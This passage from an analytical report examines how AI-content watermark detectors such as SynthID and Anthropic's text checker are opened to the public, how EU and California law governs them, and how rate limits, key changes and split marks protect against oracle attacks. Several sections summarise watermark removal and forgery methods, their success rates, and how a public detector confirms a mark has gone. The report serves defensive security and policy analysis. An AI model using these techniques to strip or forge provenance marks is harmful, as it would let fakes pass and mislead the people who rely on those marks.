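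Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think*, also fears that platforms will treat the presence of a mark, or even its absence, as evidence that content is unlawful or deceptive. She expects free detectors to help with problems such as student plagiarism, but also to encourage censorship. Vetting users would do little to prevent platforms from misusing the results, because large platforms would be among the first customers a company approved.

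### How open the detectors are today

Google launched its SynthID Detector portal in 2025 with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. It opened the portal to everyone on 7 October 2026, the date of its announcement (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*), though Rijo, citing TechCrunch, puts the opening a day earlier. Users have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and a Google representative confirmed to Simons (2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*) that there is no other way to access it. The portal recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Google says it will soon recognise Apple's.

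The portal gives one of two results, "Watermark detected" or "Watermark not detected". For video and audio it also shows which segments carry the mark, so one query can reveal more than one bit. Rijo reports that the terms set daily limits and ban automated bulk checks. Google deletes each upload after returning the result, but keeps a "media signature", a kind of fingerprint of the file, for 24 hours.

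People can also query the detector outside the portal. The Gemini app checks for marks from Google's own tools, and Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* gives the app's limit as about ten images, ten videos and ten audio files in any 24 hours. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says people can also check in Search and Chrome. Unless Google counts all these queries together, a person who uses several of the services can make more queries than any one of them allows.

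Businesses that need to check files in bulk will eventually be able to use Google's Content Detection API, which lets their software send images directly. Google previewed it in May 2026 to trusted partners including Shutterstock, Snap and Canva, as InfoQ reported in *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API*. In its most recent reply in the forum thread, Google said the API was still in private preview, for images only, with text support in development.

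Anthropic has been more cautious, offering detection of the watermark in Claude's text in private preview, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply, as can selected companies that must check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

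Anthropic offers everyone a free checker for Content Credentials, the signed information that Claude attaches to files. Opening this checker to the public is much safer than opening a watermark detector, because checking a digital signature takes only the signer's public key. That key doesn't help anyone forge a signature, so there is no hidden boundary for an attacker to find. However, the signed information isn't part of the picture itself, so a screenshot loses it.

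### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Axios reported in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* that older systems had until 2 December to comply.

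The article doesn't specify who may use a detector or how to secure it. The European Commission's Code, published in June 2026, covers both. Signing it is voluntary, and Anthropic has signed. Edwards notes that the Code isn't binding but expects it to carry a lot of weight in any enforcement case. The table lists the provisions that matter most for oracle attacks.

| Provision of the Code | Consequence for an oracle attack |
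|---|---|
| The detector is free, and open to the public if the public may see the content | Anyone can send queries |
| Authorities, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups get free access with no limit on volume | An attacker with one of these accounts has unlimited queries |
| Companies may restrict detection of text watermarks to verified experts for now | Fewer people can attack text detectors |
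| Companies delete uploads at once and may keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs, for security | The company has little material for comparing queries |
| Companies follow best practice in cybersecurity where uncontrolled access could compromise the mark, and the Code encourages rate limits | The company may slow attackers down |
| A replacement detector must still recognise older marks | Old keys stay in use |

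The exception for text exists because text detectors are less reliable and may mislead the public, not because of oracle attacks. It lasts until better detectors become the state of the art.

A company can also satisfy the Code by publishing a program that people run on their own computers, or a specification from which anyone can write one. Nobody can count or limit queries to such a program, so it is the sealed box that Kalker and colleagues worried about in 1998. The Code encourages research on detectors that run locally. But if a watermark depends on a secret, local software would be hard to reconcile with the provision on uncontrolled access, so a company is more likely to choose an online service.

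By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service that passes each query to the right company. That company might then not see who sent the query. The shared service would have to enforce any limit on queries per person, and all the companies would depend on how well it did so.

California has similar rules for images, video and audio. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) took effect on 2 August 2026, after an amendment delayed it by seven months. It requires a free, public detection tool that other software can call. The original text allowed reasonable limits on access in response to "demonstrable risks to the security or integrity" of the company's AI system, but it was unclear whether a threat to the watermark alone would count.

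A further amendment, SB 1000, became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that companies may now limit access to the tool to prevent malicious misuse, a reason that fits oracle attacks better. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) reports that the bill's author, Senator Becker, had acknowledged that some marking methods can't yet withstand "adversarial exploitation". The amendment also extends the law to AI systems with fewer than a million monthly users and lets a company rely on another company's tool.

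However, SB 1000 may make it harder to limit queries per person. A company can't make access depend on personal information beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the law. Requiring an ordinary account might be allowed, but a company would have a harder time justifying a demand for a phone number or an identity document, even though these would make it difficult for an attacker to open many accounts.

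From 1 January 2027, large platforms in California will also have to look for provenance data in a standard format and show users what they find. None of these rules requires a text detector, so they don't oblige Anthropic to open its own to the public.

### What a daily limit achieves

The table applies two assumptions, a daily limit of 20 queries per account and five seconds per answer, to three attacks from earlier sections: the 30-query attack on HiDDeN, the 2,000-query attacks on single pictures, and the batch of 268 million queries that recovers a fixed secret rotation. None of the three attacks was tested on SynthID.

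| Attack | One account | 100 accounts | 10,000 accounts | 1 million accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 sequential queries | 2 days | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 2,000 sequential queries | 100 days | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 268 million batched queries | 36,700 years | 367 years | 3.7 years | 13 days |

The batch takes 13.4 million account-days, so an attacker with ten times as many accounts can finish it in a tenth of the time. The limit therefore stops this attack only if accounts are hard to get in large numbers.

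An attacker can also spread a sequential attack over several accounts, but must still wait for each answer before sending the next query, so using more than 100 accounts doesn't make the 2,000-query attack any faster. A delay works better against this attack than a stricter limit. The attack would last at least 33 hours if every answer took a minute, and at least 83 days if every answer took an hour. A reader who wants to check one picture could probably put up with a minute. The delay would hardly affect the batched attack, because the attacker can wait for all the answers at the same time.

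The defender can also detect very large attacks by monitoring the total number of queries. Rijo reports that, according to Google, people make about a million verification requests a day. To send 268 million queries in 100 days, an attacker would need 134,000 accounts and would almost quadruple that traffic, which Google would almost certainly notice. An attack of 2,000 queries would be only 0.2% of one day's requests, too few to stand out in the total.

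To notice the smaller attack, a service has to compare queries with one another, as stateful defences do. A 24-hour record of media signatures might be enough if the service compares them across accounts and they stay similar when a picture changes slightly. An attacker who uses 100 accounts can finish in three hours, but all 2,000 related queries are then in the record at once. An attacker with a single account never has more than 20 in the record, about the minimum that Lee and colleagues' system needed to detect an attack, but takes more than three months to finish. The limit and the record therefore work better together than separately, though neither is much use against an attack that needs only 30 queries.

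A longer record would catch slower attacks, but it would be harder to justify under the Code, which allows companies to keep only minimal data for a limited time. California also forbids them to retain personal information beyond what is strictly necessary.

How much the limit matters also depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to pass off one fake photograph before an election needs to defeat the detector only once, and 100 accounts may be enough. Only someone who wants to remove or forge marks on a large scale has reason to make millions of queries to recover a long-term secret.

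### What limits cost honest users

Most people would never notice a limit of 20 queries a day. A newsroom that checks 500 pictures a day would need 25 accounts, and its traffic would start to look like an attack. A platform that receives a billion images a day would need 50 million accounts. Simons also objects to the sign-in rule, because people without an account at one of three large technology companies can't check anything.

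A limit of 20 queries a day would hurt researchers the most. Gesny and Giboulot used 2,000 queries on each of 200 photographs, and one account would need about 55 years to repeat that test on a single detector under this limit. Independent researchers would have no practical way to measure how well a public detector resists attack, while a criminal who ignored the terms of use still could.

These users need a separate tier with higher limits, and the European Commission's Code gives many of them unlimited free access. But this tier is the most useful to an attacker. If the detector answered 1,000 queries a second, someone with a stolen password from one newspaper could send 268 million in about three days. The Code's list includes so many universities, newsrooms and charities that attackers will probably gain access to some of their accounts. Vetting reduces the number of possible attackers,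 but the higher limits let each one who gets through do more damage.

A company can also vary how much detail each tier receives. The Code encourages this to avoid confusing the public, but it would also help with security, because detailed scores made text watermarks much easier to forge in Milis and colleagues' tests.

Giving trusted users both unlimited queries and detailed scores would combine the two things an attacker wants most, and few honest users need both. A platform that sorts millions of uploads can usually manage with a yes-or-no answer, while an investigator who wants a score or a map of marked segments may have only a few files to check.

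### Separate marks for the public and for trusted users

A company could also give the two groups different detectors. This helps only if the detectors look for different marks, because an attacker who learns a shared mark from the public detector can also defeat the private one.

In the 512 by 512 example, suppose the owner adds two independent random patterns. The public detector tests for the first and the private detector tests for the second. An attacker who has learned the first pattern can shift each pixel by 0.54 grey levels against it, which lowers the public score from 1 to the threshold of 0.46. The typical correlation between two random patterns of 262,144 signs is only about 0.002, so the attack changes the private score by only about 0.001, and the private detector still detects the second pattern.

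The second pattern makes the watermark more visible, lowering the PSNR of the marked image from 48.1 to 45.1 dB. It helps only the investigators and courts with access to the private detector, because the public's detector now returns "not marked". An attacker can't check whether the second mark has gone.

This calculation assumes that the attacker changes the image only along the first pattern. Blur or heavy compression would weaken both marks. Two neural watermarks may also not be independent, since networks trained in similar ways could hide their marks in the same parts of an image. The text system described earlier, with one sturdy and one fragile mark, shows that two marks can share a passage, but its designers wanted to detect tampering, not to protect one mark from people who could query a detector for the other.

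One of the European Commission's options for making detectors work together uses a similar division. Companies may add a "signpost", a mark that anyone can read and that names the detector to use. An attacker could easily remove or forge the signpost but would learn nothing about the secret watermark by doing so. Users would then only have to try the companies' detectors one by one.

### Changing the key

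A company that changes its secret key regularly limits what an attacker gains by learning one key. There is good evidence that using the same secret for many pictures is risky, since this was the weakness of both Broken Arrows and the fixed secret rotation.

Lee and Chang's scheme uses a new one-time rotation for every picture, but most companies that changed keys would probably do so less often, perhaps once a month. To use a recovered key on new pictures, an attacker would have to recover it before the month ended. At 20 queries a day per account, sending 268 million queries in 30 days would take about 447,000 accounts.

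Older pictures remain exposed, however. The Code requires replacement detectors to recognise content that the company has already marked, and a detector without the old keys would be useless for most pictures in circulation. An attacker can therefore still query the detector in June about pictures marked in January. A forger with January's key could also still make a real photograph look as if an AI system had generated it in January.

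Each extra key also gives the detector another chance to raise a false alarm. After ten years of monthly changes, it would test every picture against 120 keys. If each test has a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the combined rate is about 120 in a million. To bring the combined rate back to one in a million, the correlation detector in the example would need a threshold of about 0.55 instead of 0.46, and would then miss more marks that editing had weakened. A signpost that gave the month would identify which key to try, at least until somebody altered the signpost.

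Changing keys does nothing against an attack on a single picture that ends within hours. Changing keys is also much harder for the many neural watermarks that have no real secret key, because their owner would have to train new networks each time and keep every old decoder running for the pictures already marked.

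## How much protecting the detector helps if a mark can be removed without it

The defences described so far limit what an attacker can learn from the detector's answers. Some doubt that this achieves much, because attackers can switch to methods that need few queries or none. Supporters reply that those methods damage the item more, fail more often and give the attacker no way to know whether the mark has gone.

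### Training a substitute for the detector

An attacker can avoid the detector by building an imitation and attacking that instead. Quiring and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish images marked with Broken Arrows from unmarked ones. Their attacker knew nothing about the scheme except that the mark lay in the coefficients that record fine detail. Because the attacker can see everything inside the imitation, they can easily calculate which small changes make it classify an image as unmarked, and those changes also worked on the real detector.

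The attack removed the mark from all 250 test images. The average PSNR against the unmarked originals was 39.38 dB. The standard deviation was 5.92 dB, so some images came out much worse than others. Random noise removed the mark far less often. Experts who had attacked Broken Arrows by hand achieved better image quality, but their methods worked only on that scheme, while a network can learn other schemes.

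The conditions favoured the attacker. The images were only 96 by 96 pixels, and every mark was made with the same key. The network learned from 40,000 images, half of them marked, and the researchers used another 24,000 to check that it wasn't just memorising the first set. They reported results for the best settings they found, and the attack easily got stuck before it had removed the mark.

If an attacker needed the detector to label all 64,000 images, this would take 3,200 account-days at 20 queries a day, or about a month with 100 accounts. The other defences would do little to detect the attack, because the queries can be ordinary, unrelated photographs that lie far from the boundary. Once the substitute exists, the attacker works offline, so stricter limits can then only stop the attacker from checking the results. Anyone who can get images from the marking system may not need the detector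 even for training, because they already know that those images are marked.

A substitute detector can learn only what marked images have in common. A secret key that makes each mark look like fresh noise, as in Gunn and colleagues' undetectable watermark, therefore gives some protection against substitutes, while a limit on queries gives none.

### The argument that any watermark can be removed

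Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) raise a more general objection in *Watermarks in the Sand*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, no scheme can put a strong watermark on a generative model's output. A watermark is strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly reducing the output's quality. A weak watermark only has to survive specified changes, such as those below a certain size. Lee and Chang's √2 theorem limits the size of the change, so it concerns weak watermarks and doesn't contradict this result.

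A student who wants to get rid of an essay's watermark can use a different, unmarked essay that would get the same grade. In the proof, the attacker has two tools. One is a judge that scores the quality of any answer to the prompt. The other makes small random edits, such as replacing a few words, and each edit has at least a fixed chance of preserving quality.

The attacker edits the text repeatedly, keeping each new version only if the judge scores it at least as high as the original. This produces a random walk among good answers. Zhang and colleagues assume that such edits can lead from any good answer to any other, and that the walk doesn't fall into a fixed cycle. Under these assumptions, after enough steps the current text depends only on the editing tool and the judge, not on the starting text. Neither the tool nor the judge depends on the secret key.

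The detector therefore has no better reason to call the final text marked than any other good answer written without the key. If its false-alarm rate is ε, then

P(mark removed) ≥ (1 − ε)(1 − δ)

where δ measures how much the final text still depends on the starting one, and shrinks as the walk gets longer. At a false-alarm rate of one in a million, a long enough walk almost always succeeds. To catch most of these texts, the detector would have to call most good answers marked, including those written by people. Hiding, randomising or monitoring the detector makes no difference, because the attacker never uses it.

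The simplest version of the theorem guarantees only about half this success rate, because it assumes that the walk works when the marked answer is of at least median quality. A longer version guarantees nearly the full rate. The number of edits the attacker must try grows in proportion to t/p, where t is the number of steps it takes until the walk's result barely depends on where it started, and p is the share of edits that preserve quality. The theorem doesn't give a value of t for real text or images.

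Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks. It lowered the average detection scores from between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations above the level expected by chance to between 0.7 and 1.6. GPT-4 compared the successfully attacked texts with the marked ones on a scale from −1 to +1, and its ratings averaged between −0.07 and −0.09, a very slight preference for the marked texts. The model that made the edits was much weaker than the one that wrote the texts. When the weaker model wrote 40 texts by itself, GPT-4 rated the marked text much better every time.

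The attack also brought the average scores for two image watermarks close to or within the range of unmarked images, with slightly more loss of quality. Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary, because the model that edited the images wasn't much weaker than the one that generated them.

### Where the assumptions may fail

Some prompts have only one good answer, such as a set of equations with a single solution in a fixed format. Random edits can't produce another good answer, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the model can't embed a watermark either. They expect this to help attackers as models improve. In a thought experiment, an attacker asks a very capable model for an answer that also meets an arbitrary condition so narrow that only one good answer satisfies it, which leaves the model no freedom to add a mark.

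The argument is weaker when the attacker needs one particular item. Someone spreading a fake photograph of a certain politician at a certain event can't use a random walk that ends at an equally good picture of something else. The judge could reject any edit that changes the scene, but the versions that pass might all be close to the original, and the mark might survive in most of them.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions on text. To find out whether the walk's result can still be traced to its starting text, they took two answers to the same prompt and edited one, making up to 1,000 single-word changes or 100 rewrites of the whole text. They then asked language models which answer the result came from. The first model was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and two stronger models resolved the rest.

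This shows that the walk was far from complete, but an attacker may not need to complete it, because a text can lose the word choices that carry the mark and still keep the subject and structure that reveal its origin.

Tests of the automatic judges that the attack uses to check text quality are more damaging to it. Harel-Canada and colleagues compared such judges with people's opinions of 795 edited texts, and the best judge had an F1 score of only 77.4%, a measure that reflects both false positives and false negatives. These errors add up over hundreds of edits. The attacks removed the mark from 26.1% of texts on average, but this fell to 10.5% when people checked whether the quality had survived.

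Those judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and Zhang and colleagues expect judges to improve as the models do. Results also vary greatly between attacks. Without a detector, Milis and colleagues' attackers removed a green–red watermark from 90% of texts by rephrasing them. The theorem rules out a watermark that is secure against every attacker with the two tools, but it doesn't show that removal is easy in practice.

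### Removing and forging marks with only the image

Several recent attacks on image watermarks use no detector. *DEMARK* (Song, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lowered the average detection rate of eight neural watermarks from 100% to 32.9%, at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. The average PSNR was 28.5 dB, equivalent to changing each pixel by about ten grey levels and below the 30 dB minimum in the first BOWS contest. Adversarial training of one detector on attacked images raised its detection rate only from 24.6% to 32.3%. *ProxyEraseAgent* (2026) reports a success rate of 94.8% across 11 watermarking systems and, like *DEMARK*, needs only a single image and no queries.

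An attacker can also train other watermarking systems as stand-ins, hoping that image changes which fool them will also fool the target. Wu and Chandrasekaran (2024) found in *The Efficacy of Transfer-based No-box Attacks on Image Watermarking* that this works only if the stand-ins closely resemble the target. An existing attack with 50 stand-ins of the same design as the target evaded detection on 99.8% of 1,000 images. When the target had a different design, the attack succeeded at most 21.1% of the time.

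Passing the images through a diffusion model required no such match. At a moderate strength, it evaded detection on 97.4% of images but changed them seven times as much, by a measure of how different two images look to people. Wu and Chandrasekaran argue that real attackers rarely know enough about a company's watermark to build close stand-ins, so earlier research overstated how often this kind of attack succeeds.

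Attackers can also forge marks without a detector. Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, copied marks from one marked image to another at an average PSNR of 31.3 dB. The table shows how much of the message the decoder read correctly from the forged images; chance would give 50%.

| Watermark | Bits read correctly in forged images |
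|---|---|
| CIN | 100% |
| MBRS | 83% |
| Video Seal | 83% |
| TrustMark | 61% |

At a false-alarm rate of one in a million, a detector for MBRS's 256-bit message accepts any image in which more than about 65% of the bits match, so a typical forgery passes easily. For a 100-bit message like TrustMark's, the threshold is about 74%, and a typical forgery fails.

Souček and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the decoder takes the picture into account. Many decoders accept a mark that came from a different picture. The researchers recommend training decoders to reject such marks, which would protect against this attack whether or not anyone can query the detector. The attack can also remove marks, but it had no effect on Broken Arrows when Gesny and Giboulot tried using it for removal.

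### What an attacker loses without the detector

Attackers usually have to change an image more without access to the detector. In the BOWS contest, Westfeld used the detector's yes-or-no answers to remove the mark at 58 dB. Song and colleagues, working without a detector, made changes about 30 times as large, although the watermarks and image sizes were different. TrustMark allows a closer comparison. An attacker with complete knowledge of the detector removed its mark at close to 60 dB, while Song and colleagues left it detectable in 58% to 68% of images at about 29 dB. An attacker who can only send queries would fall between the two.

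This difference matters less to someone who spreads fakes. Song and colleagues argue that small deviations are acceptable in a deepfake because it isn't an authentic work that anyone needs to preserve exactly. Viewers also have no original to compare it with. A visible change matters more to a thief who wants to resell a digital artwork. Computing time hardly limits either of them, since the attack takes about 0.6 seconds per image.

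Uncertainty is a bigger problem for the attacker. *ProxyEraseAgent* notes that when attackers can't check the detector, a mild edit may leave the mark in place and a strong one may damage the picture needlessly. If each attack succeeds 67% of the time, as in the tests by Song and colleagues, an attacker who publishes ten fakes should expect about three to carry a detectable mark. The chance that all ten pass is about 2%, assuming independent results.

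A public detector removes this uncertainty with very few queries. The attacker can submit each finished picture once and publish only those in which the detector finds no mark, which takes an average of 1.5 queries per usable picture. Rate limits and stateful defences can't stop this, because the attacker uses the detector as an honest person would. Song and colleagues assumed that companies let only trusted organisations query their detectors, but Google has since opened its detector to everyone.

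Goonatilake and Ateniese argue that a removal attack should count as successful only if the result also passes as ordinary content, without the processing traces their networks detected. But these traces are weaker evidence than a watermark, because they show only that somebody processed the picture, not that an AI system made it.

### Which threats hardening reduces

How much protecting a detector helps depends on how much querying it adds to what an attacker can already do. The table compares results from this section and earlier ones. Because they come from different experiments, only the large differences are meaningful.

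| Attacker's aim | Without the detector | With the detector's answers | What hardening can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an image mark and accept some damage | About two-thirds of marks at 28.5 dB | The attacker can check the result | Little |
| Remove an image mark almost invisibly | About 39 dB with a substitute | 58 dB after 100,000 queries in BOWS | A lot |
| Confirm that a mark has gone | No direct way | One query | A lot if few people have access, nothing if everyone does |
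| Remove a text mark by rephrasing | 70% to 90% | 81% to 96% with yes or no | Little |
| Forge a text mark by rephrasing | 0.4% or less | 21% to 79% with a score for every token | A lot, if the service withholds scores |
| Forge a neural image mark | Possible from one image for some systems | More chances to test and improve the forgery | Little until the decoder rejects copied marks |

A defence that burdens honest users is hard to justify if it only slows removal. A random band, for example, causes extra false alarms, but an attacker who accepts a small loss of quality can remove the mark without the detector by processing the picture in under a second. Withholding detailed scores is easier to justify because it burdens honest users less and prevents a kind of forgery that hardly ever worked without those scores.

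The impossibility argument does not cover forgery. Marked texts make up a tiny share of all good answers, so a random walk leads away from them and would almost never reach one by chance. A forger needs either information about the watermark's secret or a mark to copy. If the watermark depends on a secret key and the decoder rejects copied marks, the detector's answers may be the forger's best remaining source of information about the key, and protecting them becomes more valuable.

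A long-term secret is also worth protecting, because an attacker who has learned it no longer risks failure and visible damage with every picture.

Hardening the detector can't help when the attacker doesn't need the marked item. As Harel-Canada and colleagues note, someone with an unmarked model of similar ability can ignore the watermarked answer and generate a new one. Zhang and colleagues still see uses for weak watermarks, such as keeping AI-generated text out of training data and making cheating less convenient. Few people have a reason to attack a watermark used to filter training data, and a company that uses the watermark only for filtering can keep the detector private.
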